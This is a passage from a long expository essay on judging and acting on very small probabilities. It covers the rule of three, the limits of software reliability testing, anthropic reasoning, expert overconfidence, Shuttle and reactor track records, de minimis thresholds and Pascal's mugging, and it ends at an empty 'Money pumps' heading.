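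Time has a similar effect. Cappelen and his colleagues argue that over a few thousand years, small risks build up unless safety is nearly perfect. A risk of 0.1% a year, for example, leaves about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years. But if there is an even chance that the yearly risk is zero, the chance of survival is 52%. If the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by a tenth every year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving however long the period is. Cappelen and his colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so smoothly, because new capabilities would sometimes get ahead of the methods for controlling them. Whether such dangerous periods would keep returning depends on facts about AI and the people who build it, which multiplying probabilities can't establish.

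## What observation and past predictions show about rare events

People who distrust a product of guessed factors can count past failures or errors instead. A machine's years without failure, or a forecaster's low error rate, seem to justify a small probability of failure or error without any theory, but how small depends on the length of the record. Most of the probabilities discussed so far are much smaller than such records can support.

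### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same unknown chance *p* of failing every time somebody uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record would be a surprise. Statisticians usually call a result surprising when it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so they look for the value of *p* at which:

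(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 uses without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the machine's chance of failing on each use is less than 3 in 1,000. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

Like the physicists' bounds for colliders, 3/*n* is an upper limit rather than an estimate. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If we treat the 81 years since then as independent trials, which is generous, the rule gives an upper bound of 3.7% a year. We therefore can't use this record to tell a risk of 0.003% a year from one of 3%. A 3% annual risk would make nuclear war more likely than not within 23 years.

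### A billion flight hours

Probably the best-known target of this kind is in aviation, where any single failure that would cause a catastrophe in a large airliner should have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The European advisory text *AMJ 25.1309* explains most of the reasoning. In the past, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all such faults together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness supplies the last step, assuming that a large aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and giving each a hundredth of the total.

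By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) puts the world's commercial flights at about 100,000 a day. If every airline flew the same design and each flight lasted two hours, those flights would total three billion hours in 41 years.

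Engineers have good reasons to aim for such a low rate, even though they have no direct way to find out whether they have reached it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at the target rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, the airlines should expect one.

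Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked out what testing would involve. They were engineers at NASA, and they considered a system that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If it only just meets this requirement, the average wait for the first failure is:

| Copies on test | Expected wait |
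|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Testing is particularly unhelpful with software because software doesn't wear out. A fault is present from the start but has no effect until a particular combination of inputs triggers it. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each repair usually prevents fewer failures than the one before and takes longer to reach. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in one experimental program and found that programmers would need to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.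 This estimate assumes that no repair introduces a new fault, though repairs sometimes do.

Bayes' rule gives much the same answer. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

So 1,000 hours without a failure give an even chance of 1,000 more, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of a billion more. An observer can end up much more confident than this only by starting out confident, and that initial confidence needs its own justification.

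The limits vary with the system. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives new inputs once a day, and that takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Faster computers have since made long simulated tests easier to run. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that this shifts the doubt to whether the simulated inputs resemble real ones and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had meant only that every kind of evidence has some limit.

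### Arguments that replace testing

Engineers therefore reason from things they can test. They can easily measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours for an electronic part, and two such parts that back each other up will rarely fail together. If the parts sit in separate boxes with separate power supplies, engineers can reasonably treat their physical failures as nearly independent.

Some engineers hoped to do the same with software by having several teams write the same program and using the majority answer. Suppose three versions run once a second and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the errors are independent, the probability that two or more versions will be wrong together is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

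In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of a program, each written by different people from the same specification, on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

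Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on half of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 40,000, but they fail together on one in 400. This can happen even if the programmers didn't copy from one another or make the same mistake.

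Two versions can easily pass a long test without a joint failure even if their failures are not independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would put joint failures at around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the real rate is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Engineers who ran the system for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might conclude that the versions were independent. No feasible experiment can show independence at rates this low, although experiments can disprove it when joint failures are common.

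A company's track record has a similar limit. If its methods have produced *n* excellent systems out of *n*, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being excellent too. Ten successes give 92%, which is encouraging but nowhere near enough. This calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that resemblance for software.

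Together, this evidence supports a stronger claim than any one part of it, though Littlewood and Strigini think it still falls well short of 10⁻⁹. Designers can at least make the argument easier to check by keeping interacting components few enough, and their interactions simple enough, for a reliability calculation to include them properly, as Johnson and Butler recommend in *Design for Validation*.

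Regulators have mostly stopped asking for a numerical failure probability for software. The aviation guidelines of the early 1990s described good practice for writing and checking programs but set no numerical target for software errors, because nobody could estimate them reliably. British nuclear inspectors instead told plant designers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and to add a separate safeguard if they needed greater reliability.

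Aviation has a good safety record, but a risk calculation can still leave out an important risk. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

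The failure-free records discussed so far are all for machines whose failure an outside observer could have seen. Humanity's record of survival is more unusual, because anyone who checks whether humanity has survived will find that it has.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a huge volcanic eruption. Suppose such an eruption had a 50% chance of happening at some point in our past, and that beings like us had only a 10% chance of existing today if it happened but would certainly exist if it didn't. The probability that the eruption happened and we exist is then 5%, while the probability that it didn't happen and we exist is 50%. So we should expect to find traces of the eruption only about one time in 11, even though it had a 50% chance of happening. If the eruption would certainly have prevented our existence, we could never find traces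 of it, however likely it was, but none of this makes an eruption tomorrow any less likely.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years is weaker evidence that planets are safe than it seems. Even if something sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still be in one of the few places that had escaped so far.

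The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that the historical record is not biased in this way. If catastrophes were frequent, we would probably not be here, so our existence is ordinary evidence against frequent catastrophes. His objection is strongest when we ask what would have happened to life on this particular planet, and seems weaker in a universe so large that observers exist somewhere whatever the risk.

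Both sides can avoid the dispute by using evidence that doesn't depend on our being alive, as physicists did when they cited the Moon's survival. Tegmark and Bostrom note that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. We would know if one had, because its mass would still affect the orbits of the other planets.

This check doesn't work for vacuum decay. Its bubble would travel at the speed of light, so the light from another planet's destruction would reach us at the same time as the bubble. Tegmark and Bostrom get around this by using the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

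Suppose that equal numbers of habitable planets formed five billion and nine billion years after the Big Bang, and that vacuum decay destroys any given region once every billion years on average. A region is then e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to survive until the earlier date as until the later one. Nearly all observers would live on the older planets, and we would be unusual to live on a young one. Tegmark and Bostrom repeated this reasoning with a realistic estimate of when habitable planets formed. If such catastrophes came more often than once every 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. If they came more often than once every 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the risk is at most about one in a billion per year.

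They then used the Brookhaven review's suggestion that comparable collisions happen in nature at least 1,000 times as often as in colliders. This gave the bound mentioned earlier of 10⁻¹² per year for collider disasters.

Adrian Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* points out that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate and only affect planets after they form, a planet that formed early is as likely as one that formed late to survive long enough to produce observers. The Earth's formation date is then no evidence of how often catastrophes strike. The argument works only for catastrophes that ruin a region of space for planets that have yet to form, such as vacuum decay. The longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, in which they thank Kent for spotting loopholes,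 relies on the formation date mainly for that case.

Kent also thought the factor of 1,000 was too generous. On the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, it could be as low as ten.

Tegmark and Bostrom say that the bound covers only natural events that would permanently sterilise a planet. It doesn't apply to nuclear war, engineered diseases or other dangers that depend on recent technology, because the Earth's four-billion-year history contains no trials of them.

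### People who gave enormous odds

When there are no trials to count, people often rely on someone's confidence. Psychologists can test whether such confidence is reliable by collecting many confident claims and checking how often they are true.

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people pairs of causes of death, asked which killed more Americans, and had them state the odds that their answer was right. At low odds, people were fairly well calibrated. But when they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, which justifies odds of less than 3 to 1. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. At odds of a million to 1, they should have been wrong about once in a million answers, but they were wrong at least 100,000 times as often.

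The researchers suspected that people might not understand odds, so they gave one group a lecture on the subject first. This helped a little, but people still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been about right. Most were also willing to bet on their answers.

The choice of questions can make people seem more overconfident than they are. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues showed in 1991 that overconfidence almost vanished when they asked about German cities picked at random, where the clues people normally use are reliable. It persisted with general-knowledge questions chosen in the usual way, which tend to include more surprising answers. People who say "a million to one" about causes of death also probably just mean that they feel sure. The experiments are strong evidence against trusting extreme odds based on a feeling, but they provide little evidence about odds based on a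 calculation.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Fischhoff studied a more careful group, physicists, who state how far off their published measurements might be. Later measurements are precise enough to check those estimates. They examined 27 measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958. The true value should have fallen within the middle half of each physicist's stated range about half the time, and it did in 11 of the 27 cases. It should have fallen outside a 98% range about once in 50 times, but it did in three of the 27.

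Experts can agree on a value and still be wrong by much more than their stated margin of error. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the available measurements of the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value today is about 299,792, so his was off by roughly four times the stated margin. Experimenters tend to look harder for mistakes when they get an unexpected answer, so their results can agree for reasons unrelated to the true value.

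Forecasting tournaments offer more recent evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, about many future events, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The institute's 2025 review reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. In July 2025, two companies announced that their systems had done it.

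That was a bad miss, but it doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, because about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. Testing their calibration takes many such forecasts. By the rule of three, someone who claims that the events they call one-in-a-thousand really are that rare needs about 3,000 resolved forecasts without a miss to support the claim, and about three million for one-in-a-million events. We can therefore use tournaments to learn who is good at distinguishing 5% from 20%, but for much smaller chances we are extrapolating.

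Estimates also depend on how people are asked to answer. The same institute had earlier found that members of the public put the chance of human extinction several powers of ten lower when the form let them answer "1 in" some number and listed familiar rare events for comparison. Estimates that change this much with the design of a form are a poor measure of the risk.

### Shuttles, reactors and banks

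Some organisations have published a tiny probability and then run enough trials to test it, as NASA did with the Space Shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while the engineers he asked said about one in 100. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

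The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. *Challenger* broke up on the 25th flight and *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been.

The 24 successful shuttle flights before *Challenger* could not have supported the managers' figure, since the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12.5% on the chance of failure. Better evidence came from a study Feynman cites of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that failed on *Challenger*, in which about one in 25 had failed. Hot gas had also eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several earlier shuttle flights. Because the seals had held, NASA inferred that there was a safety margin, even though the designers had never meant them to erode at all. Price recounts that engineers at Thiokol, which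 made the boosters, argued the night before the launch against launching in the cold, but managers overruled them.

Nuclear power is harder to judge. In 1975 an American government study under Norman Rasmussen estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Three famous accidents have followed, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 years in total, so on Rasmussen's figure we should have expected one accident. The chance of three or more would be about 8%, which is low enough to cast some doubt on the estimate but not to rule it out.

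The observed rate depends on what one counts. Counting each of the three Fukushima reactors separately gives five damaged cores, or one per 4,000 years of reactor operation. Analysts who include partial melts in early and experimental reactors find a higher rate. But Rasmussen studied American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no American regulator would have licensed. Only Three Mile Island falls within the class he described. Also, a single tsunami flooded the backup generators for all three Fukushima reactors, so they are poor evidence of three separate failures.

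A review panel concluded in 1978 that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the American regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. But the study's account of what might go wrong was much better than its headline number. The team had warned that small leaks and operator mistakes were a larger danger than the burst pipes most engineers worried about, and a stuck valve and confused operators caused the accident.

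In August 2007 some of Goldman Sachs's investment funds lost heavily, and the bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how far a typical day's result lies from the average. *How Unlucky Is 25-Sigma?* (2008), by Kevin Dowd and colleagues, calculates that if daily results follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), a loss of 25 standard deviations should happen once in about 10¹³⁵ years of trading. Such a loss on any given day would be about 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely than a match between two random identifiers.

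The bank had not been that unlucky, because large market losses are much more common than the bell curve implies. Under a curve with the same standard deviation but thicker tails (a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom), the same loss is a one-in-74,000 event, or about once in 300 years. The two curves can look similar on ordinary days, so even a long run of ordinary days doesn't show which one is right. Several days of large losses in a row are also more likely when many funds hold the same investments and all have to sell at once.

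Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give the stock market crash of October 1987 as an earlier example. The market fell by about 20 standard deviations, which would also be practically impossible under a bell curve, yet banks were still quoting similar figures twenty years later.

### Estimates that held up

Famous failures make a misleading sample. If engineers correctly estimate that each of 10,000 events has a one in a thousand chance of happening, about ten will still happen. People tend to forget the roughly 9,990 that didn't, so the ten failures alone are not evidence that the engineers were overconfident.

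Selection could easily explain a result that had an 8% chance, like the record of nuclear accidents, but it can't explain the Shuttle's record, because there would have to be roughly a million space programmes to choose from.

Some very small probabilities have proved accurate. Goodwin and Wright mention the British national lottery, in which any set of numbers originally had one chance in 13,983,816 of winning the jackpot. People have bought billions of tickets, so a serious error in this figure would have shown up long ago. But it is a mistake to assume that players choose their numbers independently. In a draw in January 1995, 133 people shared the jackpot, though sales should have produced only about five winning tickets. The draw was fair, but many players had chosen numbers from the middle columns of the form.

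Weather forecasters do well with larger probabilities. When the American weather service gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains on about one in ten of those days. Forecasters make thousands of similar predictions and find out the next day whether they were right. The physicists who measured the speed of light could not check their estimates this way.

Since 1985 regulators have let twin-engine airliners fly more than an hour from the nearest airport if their engines have a low enough measured failure rate. The argument for this multiplies the small chances of each engine failing, and it seems to have held, since no well-known crash on such a route was caused by two unrelated engine failures. In 2001 a Canadian airliner lost both engines over the Atlantic because of a single fuel leak, and the pilots glided it to the Azores. Regulators had anticipated such common causes and had added maintenance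 rules, including some to keep one mechanic's mistake from affecting both engines.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, Bell's American telephone switches met a requirement of no more than three minutes out of service per year, over a great many machines, until 15 January 1990. On that day a fault in new software spread from switch to switch across AT&T's long-distance network and blocked about half of all calls for nine hours, as much time as the requirement allowed in 180 years. The earlier record was accurate, but it covered only switches running the old software.

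We learn very little from other successes. In 1999 NASA flew the *Cassini* spacecraft, which carried plutonium, close past the Earth, and estimated the chance of an accidental re-entry at below one in a million. The spacecraft passed safely, but it probably would have done so even if the chance had been one in a hundred.

The estimates that held up generally stayed close to observed frequencies. Lottery operators and engine makers had huge numbers of similar trials, and regulators who multiplied engine failure probabilities looked for causes that could make engines fail together. NASA's managers had 24 flights but claimed a failure probability of one in 100,000, and Viniar's bank extrapolated from ordinary trading days to a number with over a hundred zeros. These estimates went beyond the data by relying on things such as a bell curve or the confidence of people who wanted to launch. When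 assessing a tiny probability, it therefore helps to ask first how many comparable trials, *n*, there have been. If the claimed probability is far below 3/*n*, it depends on an argument that goes beyond the data, and that argument has to be judged.

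## When a probability is small enough to ignore

When there is good evidence that an event is very unlikely, people still have to decide whether to try to prevent it. That depends on how bad the event would be and how much money and effort preventing it would take.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*. If the loss has probability *p*, the precaution saves *p* × *L* on average, so it is worth its cost when *p* is above *C*/*L*, the break-even probability.

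The cash-register database described earlier, with its 15,000 records, had about a 2 × 10⁻²⁹ chance of containing a random collision. If a collision would cost $10,000 to sort out, the expected cost is 2 × 10⁻²⁵ dollars. A one-cent check breaks even when the chance of a collision is one in a million, so it isn't worth buying to guard against random collisions here.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that some event will kill all eight billion people on Earth. We can be extremely confident that it won't happen, but the expected toll is still eight deaths. If society will pay $10 million to prevent one death, which is roughly what American government agencies assume, it should pay up to $80 million to remove this risk. A precaution that costs $1 million breaks even at a probability of about one in 80 billion.

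The advice differs mainly because the possible losses differ in size, although the second probability is also much larger than the first. Suppose a faulty generator raises the chance of a duplicate to one in a billion as well. The expected cost of a duplicate is then a thousandth of a cent, so the company should still skip the one-cent check. Society should still be willing to spend millions on the other risk, even though both events now have the same probability and justify the same confidence.

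These calculations should use the overall probability, including the error term, rather than the stated one. They also assume that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it removes only half, the break-even probability doubles.

A small risk also grows with repetition. If each exposure has probability *p* and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* exposures is:

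1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A one-in-a-million risk has a 0.1% chance of occurring at least once in a thousand exposures, 9.5% in a hundred thousand and 63% in a million. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of injury. Someone who did this every day for 70 years would have about an 18% chance of getting hurt, and would save about 14 hours in total if looking takes two seconds.

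A pedestrian who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would never look for traffic, because the risk of each crossing is below that limit. The break-even calculation avoids this problem because seventy years of crossings multiply both the effort of looking and the expected harm by about 25,000, so the advice is the same for one crossing as for a lifetime of crossings.

### Buffon, Cournot and Borel

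The idea of a fixed cut-off is nearly as old as the mathematics of probability. In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a puzzle about what is now called the St Petersburg game. In its modern form, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 ducat to the expected winnings (a half times 2, a quarter times 4), so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) quotes a 1714 letter in which Bernoulli suggested that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero".

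In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed that people could treat any probability below one in 10,000 as zero. Mortality tables gave a man of 56 about that chance of dying within the next day, and Buffon observed that such men do not worry about it. Under this rule, only the first 13 tosses of the St Petersburg game count, because the chance that the first head comes on the fourteenth is one in 16,384. This makes the game worth 13 ducats.

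Buffon's figure is open to doubt even on his own terms. The mortality tables include men who were already dying, so a healthy man's chance of dying was lower. And a man of 56 who doesn't expect to die tomorrow may still have made a will.

Other mathematicians used a similar idea to explain how probabilities relate to the world. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) traces it to Jacob Bernoulli, Nicolaus's uncle, who wanted to connect an event's probability with how often it happens. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance that heads make up less than 48% or more than 52% of the results is about one in 16,000. Someone who treats such an unlikely outcome as practically impossible can predict that the share of heads will fall between those limits, and can stop believing the coin is fair if it doesn't.

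In 1843 Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, argued that probability theory connects to the world only because events of infinitely small probability do not happen. Émile Borel later called this "the only law of chance". Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 book, the *Grundbegriffe*, gave probability its modern axioms. In *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, Shafer and Vovk (2006) write that the book also contained a philosophy of how those axioms connect to experience, including a version of Cournot's principle.

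Borel gave different limits for different purposes. He thought one person could neglect a probability of 10⁻⁶, since Parisians go out every day even though newspapers report accidents to people like them. For the whole Earth he suggested 10⁻¹⁵, and for the cosmos 10⁻⁵⁰. The limit for the Earth is a billion times stricter than the limit for a person, which is roughly what is needed when a billion or more people each take the same risk. A match between two given identifiers, at about 2 × 10⁻³⁷, is negligible by the limit for the Earth but not by the limit for the cosmos.

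Jacob Bernoulli and Cournot were mainly concerned with what to expect and when to reject a theory. Buffon's rule was also about how to act, and justifying that part requires a further argument.

### The improbable identifier that appears every time

Taken literally, Cournot's principle is false. Each identifier a generator produces had only a 1 in 5.3 × 10³⁶ chance of appearing, far below Borel's limit for the Earth, yet programmers see millions of such events every day.

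The usual remedy is to require that somebody single out the event in advance. If a programmer writes down an identifier and the generator then produces it, the programmer should suspect a fault or a trick. A simple pattern can serve the same purpose even if nobody wrote it down. An identifier whose random bits were all zeros would look suspicious because few patterns are so easy to describe. Even if we allow a million such patterns, the chance that a sound generator produces any of them is only about 2 × 10⁻³¹. The duplicate of May 2026 was the kind of event singled out in advance, since the database already had a rule against repeats.

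The statistician Glenn Shafer now recommends testing a theory by betting against it instead of looking for events of small probability. A critic who starts with one dollar, bets at the odds the theory implies and ends up with a million dollars has strong evidence against it. The critic must bet before seeing the result, so nobody can pick out an "amazing" identifier after the draw. The size of the winnings also measures the strength of the evidence, so there is less need for a sharp line between possible and impossible.

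The same difficulty affects catastrophes. Any sufficiently detailed account of the next ten years has a tiny probability, but one such account will prove true. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and could happen in a million equally likely ways. Each way then has a chance of one in 20 million. A critic who dismisses each way separately as too improbable has dismissed the full 5% without giving any reason to think the disaster unlikely.

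The grouping problem affects any rule that ignores outcomes below a certain probability. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an offer of ten more years of happy life with a probability of one half. If the ten years count as one outcome, the offer is excellent. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable limit. If the rule ignores them all, the offer is worthless.

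Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small share of the total probability at each end, except to break ties. They call this tail discounting. Dividing an outcome into a thousand variants no longer matters, because the variants stay next to each other in the ranking. But this works only within a single decision, so it doesn't help the pedestrian, who makes a new decision at every road.

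### Pascal's mugging

Even if multiplying probability by stakes handles the pedestrian and playground cases better than a cut-off does, some people still want a cut-off. Their main reason is that multiplying can lead to strange choices when the stakes have no upper limit.

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead offers to use magic powers to repay his victim many times over for his wallet. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and the victim thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) that the mugger will keep his word. Handing over the wallet then has a positive expected value if the mugger promises something worth more than $100 quadrillion. If the victim lowers his estimate, the mugger can raise the offer. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an eternity in heaven makes it worth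 living as a believer.

The victim can reply that larger promises are less believable. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be true, raising the promise never raises the expected gain. That seems a sensible way to treat promises from strangers. As with the pencilet, the victim could equally well imagine a stranger who rewards people for *refusing* muggers.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives a case that is harder to dismiss. A donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested that positronium could store and process information in the far future. With the right kind of universe and a great deal of luck, the research could lead to infinitely many happy lives. The chance might be one in 10¹⁰⁰, but someone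 who maximises expected value must still fund the research and let the person die. Philosophers call a view *fanatical* if it ranks any chance of a sufficiently large good, however tiny, above any guaranteed, modest one.

A tiny probability can dominate an expected value calculation even when the payoff is finite. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Petra Kosonen compares a charity that certainly saves one life with one that has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so it ranks higher by expected value, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

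Nicholas Smith proposed in 2014 that people may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. According to Wilkinson, Smith's argument is about tolerance. Everyone agrees that people may ignore an outcome with probability zero. But people have limited time and cannot work out probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule they can follow must allow a margin of error. They may therefore ignore probabilities close enough to zero.

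Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below ε, they may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. This counts against the general principle of tolerance, but less clearly against Smith's proposal. In a gamble with finitely many outcomes, Smith prefers to set the cut-off below the probability of the least likely outcome, so that nobody ignores any of them. His proposal deals with infinite games such as St Petersburg, but it would not stop the donor from backing Kosonen's second charity.

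Bradley Monton (2019) argues for ignoring very small probabilities on the grounds that people live only once. A standard reason for maximising expected value is that someone who makes the same gamble often enough will almost certainly receive about its average payoff. But a person who took a one-in-a-billion gamble every day for 80 years would have only about a 0.003% chance of ever winning. Monton thinks that people can reasonably ignore such gambles if they care how their lives actually go.

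Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for personal choices. For moral choices, he answers that so many people make decisions that affect the world that a policy of taking long shots may benefit the group even if it never benefits most of its members. But this works only if the gambles are reasonably independent. If a million donors pay for positronium research and the universe has the wrong structure, they all fail.

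Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives an epistemic justification for treating tiny probabilities as zero. The donor's estimate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is the clearest example, since no evidence could distinguish it from 10⁻⁸⁰ or 10⁻¹²⁰. But this is a reason to distrust the estimate, and it justifies ignoring unsupported stories better than it justifies ignoring well-measured small risks.

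### Objections to de minimis thresholds

Regulators and risk analysts call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore, but they have not agreed on how small that is. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) mentions proposed thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹².

One suggestion for avoiding a numerical cutoff is to ignore any risk that scientists could never detect afterwards. Sven Ove Hansson gives a counterexample in which two substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point. The first raises it from almost nothing, so scientists can identify the victims. The second raises it from 10% to 10.5%, so the extra deaths may go undetected among the others, even though it kills just as many people.

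Martin Peterson prefers a vague limit, like the number of hairs below which a man counts as bald. He thinks 10⁻⁶ may be a borderline case but 10⁻¹² is clearly negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether a probability is negligible depends on how many people face the risk. In an imaginary population of 10²⁰, a 10⁻¹² chance of death for each person would mean about a hundred million deaths.

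This leads to a dilemma about whose risk to count. Suppose a new chemical gives each person a one-in-ten-million chance of dying. Any village of a few hundred people could call the risk negligible. But if 100 million people use the chemical, it will kill about ten of them, and the chance that it kills nobody is less than one in 20,000. A rule for ignoring small risks should not lead people to ignore a chemical that is almost certain to kill someone.

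The alternative is to apply the limit to the whole population, now and in the future, together with all the other chemicals people will use. No regulator can do that. A threshold would also no longer spare people a full analysis, which is its main practical attraction.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks *completely*. Suppose two playground paints have the same price and differ only in that one could cause cancer in a child with a very rare condition. A committee that ignored the risk would have no reason to prefer the safe paint. The committee could use small risks to break ties, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that such rules still go wrong in near-ties. If the safe paint cost a cent more, the committee would have to buy the other one.

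Terje Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied to them. The two sides may disagree more in theory than in practice. An inspector with a week to examine 500 possible hazards has to skip some, and could reasonably skip the least likely first. But that is a decision about how to use limited time, and the inspector should reverse it if one of the unlikely hazards could kill a whole town.

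In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), Martin Smith tries to keep the principle without a probability limit. He measures risk by departure from the normal course of things and lets people ignore possibilities that are sufficiently *abnormal*. A lottery win needs no special explanation, because some ticket has to win, but a bank vault that opened by itself would need one. By this standard, a random collision between identifiers seems no more abnormal than any other result, so programmers couldn't ignore it on those grounds. In practice that would hardly matter, because the harm from a collision multiplied by its probability is almost zero.

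In a 2023 reply, Lundgren and Stefánsson gave three arguments against this theory, mainly objecting to its reliance on a threshold of any kind. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to all three and suggests ways to modify the theory.

### Money pumps

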